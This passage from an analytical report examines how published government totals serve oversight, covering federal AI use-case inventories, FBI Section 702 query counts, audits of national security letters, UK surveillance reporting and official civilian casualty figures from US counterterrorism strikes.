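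ICE retired one controversial tool, the Hurricane Score, which rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. A total of high-impact systems in operation would have fallen by one for that retirement and by one for the license plate reader's return to pilot status. ICE had used the score since 2019, and its earlier inventory entries contain details that a count could not include. In 2024 the agency listed false positives and bias as risks and said that people could contest a score through an established process. In 2025, as Das and colleagues found, it listed only false positives and said that the law ruled out appeals.

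### Where the lists fall short

Many answers in the inventory are blank or nearly empty. The 2025 inventory asked whether agencies had set up adequate training for the people who operate each high-impact system, and agencies said yes for only 18.1% of those uses. That rate would have looked alarming if OMB had published it without the list, but the individual entries make it harder to interpret. VA left the question blank for all 94 of its uses, and the Justice Department always answered that training was in progress. Without the VA uses, the share with established training rises to roughly three in ten. FedScoop later found that VA had filled in the safeguard fields for 90 uses and moved four others out of operation, so the blanks were at least partly due to late paperwork.

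Completed answers can also be uninformative. In many Justice Department entries, the answer to each question about safeguards was that the "case owner" had relied on the department's governance practices. Other answers disappeared from one year to the next. In 2024 VA listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including patients' diagnoses, medications and social history, and said that the model used race, sex, age and economic status. A year later it left those fields blank, and nothing suggests that the system had changed. Das and colleagues found that one agency accounted for 89% of the answers that newly appeared on four questions, and another for 84% of those that disappeared.

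The public files may also be inaccurate. In December 2023 GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. GAO separately told DHS to add steps to verify the accuracy of its submissions, and DHS agreed.

Agencies leave other uses off the public list. GAO reported in March 2026 that the Internal Revenue Service had 126 active uses in its internal inventory, and that 65 of them, more than half, were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. GAO could see these uses because it had the internal inventory, though that was also incomplete. GAO published details of 57 uses that could safely be released.

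The gap may be larger in law enforcement. An FBI official told a 2026 conference that the bureau had 139 approved AI uses, while its January inventory listed 50 (FedScoop, 2026). The bureau said it would add the rest to the next annual inventory, so the difference may be mostly timing, but outsiders can't check that. The Department of Justice, which oversees the FBI, says it follows the standard in freedom of information law when it withholds some sensitive information, and prefers releasing part of an entry to omitting it. *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), by NAIAC, a federal advisory committee of academics and executives, recommended narrowing the exception for sensitive law enforcement uses.

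OMB has narrowed its 2024 requirement that agencies publish totals, which now covers only withheld AI uses with waivers. An agency can therefore withhold any number of other uses without publishing how many.

In 2024, agencies had to list everyday commercial uses of AI entry by entry, but for 2025 they could report them collectively by ticking a box for each task. The share of agencies that reported summarizing long documents with commercial AI rose from 39.0% to 86.7%. Some of that growth is surely real, but ticking a box is also much less work than writing an entry. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the file does not include what data they put into it or who checks the results.

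### What secret totals could borrow

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could avoid some of these problems without publishing a list. When the definition of high-impact changes, an agency could count its systems under both the old and new definitions for one year, so readers could separate the effect of the new definition from changes in the systems. NASA's jump shows that reporting both counts matters just as much when an agency starts counting something it used to leave out.

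Along with its total, an agency could also publish how many systems it added, retired, moved back to pilot status or relabeled, as in the table above. Das and colleagues recommend that agencies explain every reclassification and say whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. A secret program could publish how many systems it relabeled for each of those three reasons and keep the full explanations for cleared readers. The public would then know, for example, that a drop of ten high-impact systems came from two retirements and eight new labels. For a small agency, even these counts might point to a recognizable program, so they would need some protection.

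Reports should also count missing answers separately. A governance answer can disappear from a civilian inventory because OMB dropped the question, the agency relabeled the use, someone left the field blank or the system itself changed. An agency that reports "30 of 50 high-impact systems tested" should also say how many of the other 20 failed the requirement, how many have tests under way and how many offices never replied.

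These counts still depend on people applying the labels honestly and consistently. The Justice Department's 2025 inventory has two entries for PATTERN, a tool that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs labeled it high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Das and colleagues noticed the contradiction because both entries were public. In a secret inventory, only a cleared reviewer with access to both offices' records could catch it. A permanent identifier for each system would make it much easier to find.

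## Surveillance statistics under Section 702

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has published yearly totals on secret surveillance since June 2014. The thirteenth set, in ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), covers 2025. The figures on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) offer the best test of aggregate reporting as oversight. The public cannot see the individual searches behind them, just as it cannot see the Pentagon's AI waivers, but surveillance court judges and Justice Department lawyers can, and the government has published much of what they found.

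### What the law allows

Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government require American phone and internet companies to hand over the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification for each broad subject, such as terrorism, along with rules for choosing targets and handling the data. If the court approves, analysts can enter a foreigner's phone number or email address for collection.

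Section 702 does not allow the government to target Americans, but when an American writes to a target, the government collects the message. Four agencies can search the raw data they receive: the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC). A U.S.-person query is a search of that data with a term that identifies an American, such as a name or an email address. U.S. persons also include permanent residents and many American companies and associations. These searches do not require a warrant and have caused most of the controversy over the law.

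### What the yearly report counts

ODNI published the first edition voluntarily, and Congress later made many of the figures compulsory. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required counts of targets and of U.S.-person queries but exempted the FBI's queries. A January 2018 law added the number of ordinary criminal investigations of Americans that the FBI opened because of Section 702 data. That number has been zero in each of the last three years. ODNI voluntarily released the FBI's query total starting with 2021, and the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) ended the FBI's exemption in April 2024. The director still has to declassify the figures before anyone can publish them, as Tulsi Gabbard did for the latest edition (ODNI, 2026).

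The same report covers traditional wiretap orders and national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records without a judge's approval. Its counting rules vary by figure, and ODNI explains them at length.

ODNI estimates the number of Section 702 targets. The estimate rose 20% in 2025, from 291,824 to 349,823, and is now nearly four times the 2013 figure of about 89,000. ODNI counts every phone number or email address as a separate target until it learns that one person uses several, which pushes the estimate above the true number of people. But a target can also be a group or a foreign government. Companies could supply a second count, as Bankston proposed in 2013, but the law lets them publish only broad ranges.

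For searches of the contents of messages, the agencies count unique terms. If analysts search for one American's email address 50 times, the total rises by one. For searches of metadata alone, such as who called whom, the NSA counts every search, so the same 50 searches would add 50. The NSA's content figure also includes terms that its lawyers approved but nobody used. One American may have ten terms, including a passport number and several email addresses, so readers cannot convert any of these totals into a number of people. Counts of court orders also differ, because ODNI counts an order that approves several certifications once, while the federal courts' administrative office counts each certification.

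A single event can greatly change an annual total. The number of Americans' identities that the NSA revealed to other agencies on request nearly doubled in 2025, from 12,873 to 24,487. ODNI attributes the increase to one intelligence report about foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. Without that explanation, the increase would have looked like a surge of interest in Americans.

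ODNI publishes no estimate of how many Americans' communications the agencies collect. Members of Congress have asked for one for more than a decade, and in 2017 Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, told senators that a meaningful estimate was infeasible. Making one is difficult because an email address does not reveal its owner's nationality, and finding out would mean investigating people who don't interest the analysts. But a random sample would require far fewer inquiries than a full count, and the agencies already presume a nationality for unknown people when they count searches. The nearest published figure is the 4,043 NSA intelligence reports in 2025 that referred to at least one U.S. person, but the NSA's records do not readily show whether a reference came from Section 702 or from other surveillance.

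### Real change and redefinition in the FBI's count

The FBI receives data on only about 3% of Section 702 targets, those relevant to its own national security investigations, but its searches for Americans have produced the most dramatic numbers in the series. All figures in the table use the current counting rule. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the figures through 2024, and ODNI has since added those for 2025.

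| 12 months to November | FBI U.S.-person query terms | Changes during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches stop including Section 702 data by default; lawyers must approve large batches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches on politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated errors; lawyers must approve all batches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | RISAA requires prior approval for every U.S.-person query |
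| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI starts logging searches made with a filter tool |

The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November because the surveillance court asked for quarterly reports on that cycle. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), which first reported the latest total, described a rise from December 2024 to November 2025, although the two totals it compared each cover a full year.

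ODNI originally gave a higher figure for 2021, which the online encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* puts at 3.4 million, falling to about 204,000 in 2022. That count included repeated searches for the same term. With the 2022 figures, the FBI began removing duplicates, as the CIA and NCTC already did. The new rule lowers the 2021 total by about 13% and the 2022 total by about 40%, but it does not explain the fall between the two years, which is 94% on the old count and 96% on the new one. Comparing 3.4 million with 119,383, the 2022 total without duplicates, would mix the two counts.

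Part of the fall from 2021 to 2022 occurred because the 2021 count was unusually high. Most of the increase between 2020 and 2021 came from batch jobs, which run many search terms at once, in a single investigation of foreign hackers. From 2020 to 2022, the count fell 86%.

Software changes account for much of the rest of the decline. Until mid-2021, a search across the FBI's databases included Section 702 data unless the agent opted out, and Justice Department lawyers found that many agents did not know they were searching it. In June and August of that year, the FBI changed its two main systems so that agents had to opt in. That change would have lowered the total even if agents had been as interested in Americans as before. It still improved privacy because far fewer searches reached Americans' messages. In April 2024, the surveillance court said that the "striking" decline alone showed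 that the FBI's practices had become less intrusive.

The 90% fall between 2023 and 2024 is harder to explain. ODNI attributes the low numbers in large part to technical and policy controls and to "individual caution" about the new rules. This is plausible, but according to the Justice Department's inspector general, neither the FBI, the department's National Security Division nor the inspector general had analyzed the reasons. Witnesses blamed the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of losing access to the data, which some called "FISA jail". None of the witnesses who run searches said they were reluctant to do so themselves.

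The FBI's total number of searches rose by 34% in 2025. ODNI called this increase slight, and in the same summary used the same word for a 1.5% fall in other agencies' searches. Some of the rise is benign, because prosecutors must look for evidence that could help a defendant, and the FBI's searches for this and similar legal duties rose from 113 to 1,081. Those searches could explain at most about half of the rise, since their count includes duplicates and the overall total does not.

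The FBI's total for U.S.-person queries is too high because of how it counts batch searches. If one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, the FBI's systems count all 50 as U.S.-person queries so that the stricter safeguards apply to the whole batch. In the latest year the FBI ran 3,486 approved searches with the batch tool. ODNI does not estimate how many of those concerned foreigners.

### Improper searches and unlogged ones

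None of these totals shows whether a search was lawful. An FBI search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, and the agent must have specific facts to support that expectation. From about 2016, reviewers at the National Security Division found more and more searches that failed this test. In October 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as agents applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The public had no FBI query total for those years because of the exemption.

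Violations in 2020 and 2021 included a batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and searches for members of Congress and people arrested during the 2020 protests. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches at the peak, in late 2020 and early 2021. Dividing that number by the yearly total would not give an error rate, because the periods differ and one count may include duplicates that the other excludes. Someone who saw only the 2021 total and its note about foreign hackers would have had no reason to suspect a search for campaign donors.

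The court also questioned implausible zeros in the government's reporting. From 2018 the FBI needed a court order to read the results of certain searches run solely to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021 it had never applied for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations of the requirement. The department also reported that over three months the FBI had run no searches on Americans solely for evidence of a crime, which the court said "strains credulity". No comparable body reviewed the Pentagon's report of zero AI waivers.

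Labeling errors cause another gap. Agents must mark whether each search concerns a U.S. person, and a search for a U.S. person that is marked as foreign is normally left out of the count. In 2021 agents mislabeled more than 60,000 searches, and over 90% of the errors were of this kind. Accuracy has since improved a great deal. The National Security Division reviewed 11,165 searches marked as foreign, mostly from 2024, and found that 66 of them, or 0.6%, concerned U.S. persons. One agent was responsible for 37 of the 66. But ODNI does not publish how many foreign searches the FBI runs. If the FBI ran 500,000 a year, a 0.6% error rate would leave 3,000 searches for U.S. persons out of the count, more than half of the published total for 2024.

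The most serious known omission came from a filter in the FBI's main search system. After opening the communications of a targeted account, an agent could choose a name from a list of the people who had been in touch with it and see only the messages involving that person. The system did not classify this as a search, so it kept no record and, when the person was American, did not require a written reason or a lawyer's approval. National Security Division lawyers, who have no access to the system but sometimes watch FBI staff use it, noticed the filter around August 2024 and concluded that each use was a query.

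Nobody can now determine how many such searches took place. The division thought most would have met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed a search the agent had already run. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025, changed it to record every use, and turned it back on later that year.

The Justice Department reported its findings to the court in early 2025. In May ODNI published the total of 5,518, and an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) covered the steep decrease and ODNI's explanation that tighter rules were largely responsible. In October the inspector general's review described the filter. The true number for 2024 was therefore higher than 5,518 by an unknown amount, unless every American whom agents picked with the filter was also the subject of a logged search. Part of the rise in 2025 may simply be due to these searches being logged. ODNI does not mention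 the filter when it explains the FBI figures, and says that the FBI has counted consistently apart from removing duplicates.

The problem may extend beyond one tool. In March 2026 the surveillance court told the agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the rules on searches for Americans, according to The American Prospect (2026). The magazine cites a New York Times report on unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress. It also reports that the NSA uses such tools, in which case the NSA's totals could have the same gap.

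The court's 2026 opinion was secret when issued, as these opinions usually are. ODNI took almost six months to publish a redacted version of the court's March 18, 2025 approval (ODNI, 2025). Two senior senators on the intelligence committee asked for the 2026 opinion within 15 days. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) found no published version as of June 22. RISAA gives officials 180 days to review significant opinions for release, which put the deadline in September.

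### What followed the numbers

The FBI made its most effective changes before ODNI published the first total of FBI queries, which covered 2021. That year the FBI switched to an opt-in system, began requiring approval for large batches of queries, and made agents explain each search in their own words. The changes followed critical court opinions and orders from the Justice Department's leadership. In April 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland directed the FBI to fix its compliance problems, citing a November 2020 opinion in which the court found violations more widespread than it had previously believed.

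The totals had more influence on Congress as it debated Section 702, which was due to expire at the end of 2023. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) describes searches for Americans as the focal point of a bitter debate. At a Senate hearing in 2023, the FBI's deputy director and other officials defended the law as indispensable. By then lawmakers had both the query totals and the declassified court opinions, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The opinions described searches for donors and protesters, and the totals showed that searches were numerous.

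RISAA, the result of that debate, renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024. It did not require a warrant for U.S.-person queries, but it required a lawyer or supervisor to approve almost all of them and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. It also banned most searches made solely to find evidence of a crime. The act improved the statistics by requiring the FBI to publish how many searches used the batch tool, how many were meant to protect the American concerned, and how many related to someone under FBI investigation.

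The audits provided a compliance rate, which the totals never had. In the first year after RISAA, reviewers examined about 9,089 U.S.-person queries, counting duplicates, and found 127 violations. Of these, 68 failed the core legal test, but 37 were typing errors and only 18 involved agents who lacked enough facts to justify the search. An earlier FBI audit, which also covered searches of other FISA data, had found that 82% of a sample from the year to March 2021 met the standard, so compliance had improved along with the totals. The inspector general relied on the National Security Division's judgments without rechecking individual searches, and warned that one good year could not show that the problems were over.

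RISAA's requirement to audit every search ended no later than April 20, 2026. The inspector general urged the National Security Division to keep reviewing all searches, partly because the FBI's own audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and had lost its assistant director. The FBI replied that it would continue to work with the division on a full review. Checking of the published number now appears to depend on that commitment.

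### The agencies' defense and the critics' reply

The intelligence agencies defend their use of Section 702 in *Section 702 By the Numbers*, a fact sheet dated March 19, 2026. It reports that the FBI's searches for Americans have fallen 94% since 2022, that the compliance rate is 98.9%, and that Justice Department lawyers and FBI auditors review every search. ODNI adds that a search collects nothing new, since the government already holds the data lawfully. Even an empty result can help, for instance by showing that a person with a suspect's name is someone else. Many searches concern potential victims, such as companies that foreign hackers may be attacking.

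Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that agents might be failing to run searches they should run, and could miss a threat as a result. This is a serious argument against treating a falling number of searches as success, as a fact sheet does when it presents the 94% drop as an improvement.

Critics question the relevance of these figures more than their accuracy. Privacy advocates in Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden, want the FBI to obtain a warrant, and they don't consider documenting a search a substitute. They can also cite the agencies' own breakdown. In 2025, 786 search terms were meant mainly to protect the American concerned and 3,934 related to people under FBI investigation. The other 2,693, over a third of the total, were in neither group. Some of these were tests, some came from the month before the FBI began keeping track, and in others the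 agent was unsure of the purpose. ODNI doesn't say how many terms remain after those are excluded.

The 98.9% rate covers only searches that the FBI itself identified as U.S.-person queries, so it excludes mislabeled and unlogged searches. Critics also want the records behind the rate, and Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has sought them in court. Eddington (2026) complained in *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* that the Justice Department was still withholding them about four weeks after a federal judge's March 18 order. The agencies issued their fact sheet one day after that order.

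Some outside readers are less suspicious. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), discussing a new report by the government's privacy board, said that many of the 2024 reforms were going ahead "without much drama". It also said that the outside experts who advise the surveillance court had helped win further restrictions. But the author doubted that the public had enough facts even to debate the harder questions.

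### The law in late 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, a day after the House failed to pass a short extension, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. Collection continued because the law's transition rules keep the court's March approval in force until it runs out. The Congressional Research Service says the court keeps its oversight role in the meantime. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

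The approval lasts until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the yearly defense bill. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, has warned that a renewal next year would look very different. Wyden opposes any renewal in the current session without major reforms, and told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close.

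The duty to publish the statistics is in a different part of FISA, so it survived the repeal. But ODNI usually releases its report in April or May. If it keeps to that schedule, the 2026 totals will come out after the court's approval expires, and too late to inform a vote in the current session or the first weeks of the next.

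## National security letter counts and the audits that tested them

The FBI also reports totals for national security letters, and an inspector general compared those totals with the case files. The letters are demands for customer records that the FBI sends to phone companies, internet providers, banks and credit agencies. The FBI can use them to find out whom a person called, for example, but not what they said. The Patriot Act of 2001 made the letters much easier to issue. The records no longer had to concern a foreign power or its agent, only to be relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, and the heads of the FBI's 56 field offices could sign the letters themselves. By the FBI's count, its requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 39,000 in 2003.

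Congress ordered an audit when it renewed the act in 2006. The resulting *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, found that the totals Congress had been receiving were significantly too low.

### How the FBI counted

A national security letter that asks a phone company about seven numbers contains seven requests, and the FBI reported requests, not letters. From 2003 to 2005 its database showed about 44,000 letters in terrorism and counterintelligence cases, containing about 138,000 requests. In 2004, nine letters in a single investigation asked about 11,100 phone numbers, roughly a fifth of that year's requests. Without those letters, requests rose moderately and steadily over the three years instead of peaking in 2004.

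The counts of national security letters came from the memos that agents wrote to request approval for them. Field offices entered these memos into the FBI's electronic case system, and headquarters staff copied the details by hand into a Microsoft Access database. The Justice Department used that database to compile a classified report to Congress every six months. Nobody had to keep a signed copy of the letter itself, and three of the four field offices that the auditors visited had not kept copies.

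Even a perfect database would have given Congress an incomplete total, because the law did not require reports on two of the five kinds of letter, including demands for full credit reports. The public received even less information. The Justice Department's first public report, in April 2006, listed 9,254 requests for 2005, while the FBI's count was about 47,000. The law allowed the department to leave out requests about foreigners and requests that sought only a subscriber's details, such as the name behind a phone number.

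### What the files contained

In May and June 2006 the auditors visited New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco, four of the eight field offices that had issued the most requests. They picked 77 investigative files, examined up to five letters in each, 293 in all, and compared the files with the database. Of the 77 files, 31 contained letters missing from the database, and eight lacked letters that the database listed. Overall, the files held about 17% more letters than the database.

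The auditors then compared the number of requests in 212 letters with the number the database recorded for them, and found that 30 letters did not match. In 21 of those, the letters contained 194 requests and the database showed 36. In the other nine, the letters contained 18 and the database showed 38. Overall, the files held 22% more requests than the database, and the shortfall came entirely from the 21 undercounted letters, about a tenth of the sample.

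| Problem, 2003 to 2005 | How the auditors found it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Letters missing from the database | Opened case files | 17% more letters in the files |
| Wrong number of requests for a letter | Read the letters | 22% more requests in the files |
| Memos entered after the six-month report | Compared the database with the reports | Almost 4,600 requests never reported |
| Blank or mistyped dates | Searched the database | 477 requests never reported |
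| Records lost when the database malfunctioned | Compared the database with the reports | About 8,850 requests, or 6% |

The reports to Congress left out the late memos because each report covered only its own six months. If a field office entered a March memo in August, it would be in the database but not in any report. Typing errors had the same effect, since a search for letters from 2003 would not find one dated "12/31/203". The malfunction removed requests that had already been reported, and the inspector general could estimate the loss only because the earlier reports to Congress still included them.

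An analyst could have found the last three problems in the table from headquarters. Late memos and bad dates kept about 5,100 requests out of the reports, about 3.5% of the 143,074 requests the auditors could count for the three years. The FBI had noticed the delays itself and told Congress in March 2006 that its final numbers might "change slightly". That fairly described the errors visible in the database, but the much larger shortfall was discovered only when someone read the letters.

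The FBI's figure of 47,000 requests for 2005 had no margin of error, so a member of Congress could not tell from it whether the bureau had recorded every request or only four out of five. By checking files, the auditors could measure how far off the database was and whether its count was too high or too low.

The auditors chose the offices and files by judgment, not at random, so the 22% applies to those files and may not hold for the whole FBI. If it did, more than 31,000 requests would have been missing. From this sample, the inspector general could conclude only that the true number was "significantly higher" than the FBI had reported.

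### A default that hid Americans

The reports to Congress also divided investigations by whether they concerned a U.S. person. For two major types of request, the database listed the subject as a foreigner by default. The auditors found that the database gave the wrong status for 26 of 212 memos (12%), in every case listing an American or presumed American as a foreigner. Because these errors all ran in the same direction, they could not partly cancel out as random typing errors would have. They affected one of the most sensitive trends in the data, the share of requests that came from investigations of U.S. persons, which grew from about 39% in 2003 to 53% in 2005 among requests with a recorded status.

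An AI inventory could go wrong in the same way. If its entry form defaulted to "not high-impact," hurried or careless entries would lower the count of risky systems.

Other errors raised the count of people. The database counted "John T. Doe" and "J.T. Doe" as two people, and it counted a person twice if two field offices sent letters about him. It also had no field for whether a letter concerned the subject of an investigation or somebody else, such as a person the subject had phoned, a distinction that the Patriot Act had made important. The FBI could not estimate how many of its requests concerned people it was not investigating.

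### Violations that nobody had reported

FBI staff had to report possible rule violations to the bureau's lawyers, who decided which to pass on to the president's Intelligence Oversight Board. Over three years, staff across the FBI reported 26 possible violations involving national security letters, and the lawyers passed on 19.

In the 77 files they reviewed, the auditors found 22 more possible violations, none of which had been reported. These were in 17 files, or 22% of the sample. One office had sent a letter 22 days after its authority to investigate had lapsed. In another case, agents had demanded full credit reports in a counterintelligence investigation, although the law allowed that only in terrorism investigations. In ten of the 22, the company had mistakenly sent records for the wrong phone number or for too long a period, but the FBI had not reported receiving those records.

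The FBI made 26 reports for some 44,000 letters, a rate of about 0.06%. The auditors had 22 findings in 293 letters, a rate of 7.5%, which is more than a hundred times as high. The comparison is rough because the sample was not random, but such a large gap is hard to attribute to the choice of files. The inspector general saw no reason to think the four offices were worse than the others and concluded that a significant number of violations across the FBI had gone unreported.

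The auditors found no deliberate violations in the files. Most of the errors came from agents who confused one type of letter with another or did not compare the records they received with what they had requested. The FBI was also reorganizing after the September 11 attacks, under heavy pressure to prevent another. In most cases it could have obtained the same records lawfully. However, 46 of the 77 files contained violations of the bureau's own paperwork rules, such as a missing supervisor's approval or a memo that omitted the legal basis for the request.

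### Exigent letters

The most serious finding concerned "exigent letters," which were not national security letters. Between March 2003 and December 2005, a counterterrorism unit at FBI headquarters sent at least 739 of them to three phone companies, asking for records on about 3,000 phone numbers. The letters cited urgent circumstances and promised that subpoenas were on the way, but many of the requests were not urgent. The auditors checked 25 letters and could not confirm for any of them that someone had submitted a subpoena request to prosecutors before the letter went out. None of the signers had authority to sign a national security letter.

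Exigent letters had no approval memos, so they never entered the database. Recounting every national security letter in every file would have corrected the official total but still left out exigent letters. The unit sometimes arranged for a genuine national security letter to "cover" records the FBI had already obtained with an exigent letter, occasionally many months later. The FBI's total would then have included an ordinary request in the wrong period, with no sign that the FBI already had the records. The bureau kept no log of which exigent letters it had covered this way and relied on the phone companies to keep track.

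Three years later, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) described even looser methods. FBI staff had requested and obtained phone records by email, by telephone, in person and on sticky notes. Phone company employees worked on site with the FBI, which helps explain how a colleague's note could take the place of a legal demand. The companies could have counted these requests more easily than the FBI, since they had to look up the records each time, but the reporting system did not call for counts from them.

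### What the FBI fixed

The FBI accepted that its auditing and oversight had been inadequate. Director Robert Mueller tightened the approval process, banned some of the practices that the auditors had criticized and ordered a rapid internal inspection. For *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General then re-examined letters that the FBI's inspectors had already reviewed in three field offices, and found possible violations that the inspectors had missed.

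The 2008 review also found that FBI staff had reported 84 possible violations for 2006, compared with 26 for the previous three years together. CBS News' *Justice Dept. Confirms FBI Privacy Abuses* described abuses as continuing to rise. The low number of reported violations had been a bad sign in 2005, and part of the increase may simply reflect better reporting, because the FBI issued its first comprehensive guidance on what to report in November 2006, after the auditors had spent months asking about it. Glenn Fine, the inspector general, wrote in the 2008 review that it was "too early to tell" whether the reforms would fully solve the problems.

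The FBI's most useful reform was a new computer system for preparing the letters, with drop-down menus, automatically filled fields and a fixed order of approvals. A bureau spokesman said in 2008 that a new automated system would also make the reports to Congress more accurate, according to 6abc's *Audit finds more FBI privacy abuses*. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2014) attributes much of the substantial improvement in compliance by 2008 and 2009 to the system. When the review came out in August 2014, the FBI and the Justice Department had fully carried out 31 of the 41 recommendations from the three earlier reviews. Agents still sometimes received a stranger's records because they had mistyped a phone number or email address.

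The audits may also have reduced the number of requests. The FBI made significantly fewer requests from 2007 to 2009 than in the preceding years, and a few employees told the auditors that agents had turned to other methods because of the scrutiny. The auditors could not confirm this from the data. Requests returned to their usual level in 2010 and 2011.

The FBI also removed passages from the 2014 review that described the advice its lawyers had given to field offices. It removed them even from the classified version that went to Congress, although earlier reviews had included similar material. The inspector general objected in print but published the review without the passages. An inspector general may be able to read nearly everything but still need the agency's agreement to share it.

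### The count today

ODNI now publishes counts of all types of national security letter and of the requests they contain, including letters about foreigners and letters seeking only subscriber details.

| Year | Letters | Requests | Requests per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,941 | 32,617 | 3.0 |
| 2023 | 11,158 | 32,946 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 10,854 | 37,267 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 8,865 | 29,203 | 3.3 |

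Publishing both the number of letters and the number of requests is an improvement, because the two can move in opposite directions. In 2024, letters fell by 3% while requests rose by 13%, so a reader who saw only one figure would have misjudged the trend.

In a separate report to Congress, the Justice Department (2026) breaks down the requests for 2025. The FBI made 7,519 about U.S. persons, 14,004 about others and 7,680 for subscriber details alone, for which the law does not require it to determine nationality. These figures add up to ODNI's 29,203. The match rules out a copying error between the two reports, but it is weak evidence that the FBI recorded every request, since both totals come from the FBI.

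One of the flaws from 2007 remains, though the department now discloses it. The FBI's figure of 1,962 different U.S. persons may be too high, because a person whose name agents spelled in two ways counts as two people. The department also warns that its yearly total may differ from the sum of its two half-yearly totals, generally because the FBI withdrew some letters after counting them.

Neither report estimates how many requests the FBI failed to record or how many letters broke the rules. The 2014 review tested letters from 2008 and 2009, so it offers no direct evidence about the accuracy of the 2025 total.

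### When the overseer publishes the numbers

In the United Kingdom, the official who oversees surveillance also reports on it. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge who oversees surveillance by the intelligence agencies, the police and other public bodies. The Commissioner's inspectors visit these organizations and read their files, and the organizations must hand over any documents the inspectors need. Each year the Commissioner sends the prime minister a report for publication, with statistics on the use of surveillance powers, including the number of warrants.

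For the most intrusive powers, such as interception, a minister's warrant normally needs approval from one of the Commissioner's judges before it takes effect. The Commissioner's office therefore has its own record of these warrants and can count them without an agency's database. It is less able to do this for phone records, the closest British equivalent of what the FBI obtains with national security letters. When an intelligence agency wants them on national security grounds, one of its own senior officers can authorize the request, so the Commissioner depends on the agency's records and on inspections of them.

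The annual report must also include the number of errors that came to the Commissioner's attention, how many were serious and how many people the Commissioner informed about them. Agencies and phone companies must report errors they know of, and inspectors can find others. The FBI has no comparable duty to publish its violations alongside its request counts. But an error is serious only if it caused significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned, and a breach of that person's human rights is not enough by itself. Many of the 22 violations in the FBI's files, such as receiving a few extra weeks of phone records, would probably have counted as errors but not as serious ones.

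Inspectors can also miss a problem that an agency does not disclose. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had for years unlawfully kept some of the data it collected. The Commissioner did not learn of the problem until MI5 reported it in 2019, so no error total published before then could have included it.

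## Civilian casualty totals from military strikes

Civilian casualty totals count people harmed by official actions, whereas the totals described so far count the actions themselves, such as searching messages, sending letters or waiving safeguards. Outsiders can challenge casualty totals more easily, because neighbors, doctors and journalists can count the dead after an air strike. But the agency itself may know less. The FBI could have counted its letters by keeping copies, while a military that bombs a building from the air may never learn who was inside.

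### One range for seven years

On July 1, 2016, the US government released its first official total of civilians killed in its strikes on suspected terrorists away from declared battlefields. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covered strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from President Obama's inauguration in January 2009 to the end of 2015. The 473 strikes killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By these figures, civilians made up 2% to 5% of the dead.

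Private groups that tracked the strikes estimated between just over 200 and just over 900 civilian deaths for the same period. ODNI acknowledged the gap and defended its lower figure. Government analysts had drone video, intercepted communications and informants, so they might know that a man whom a local newspaper called a farmer belonged to an armed group. Terrorist organizations also planted false stories in the local press. ODNI said it did not assume that every military-age man near a target was a combatant, and that its range included people whose status analysts could not establish. If analysts followed that last rule, it would have raised the official figure.

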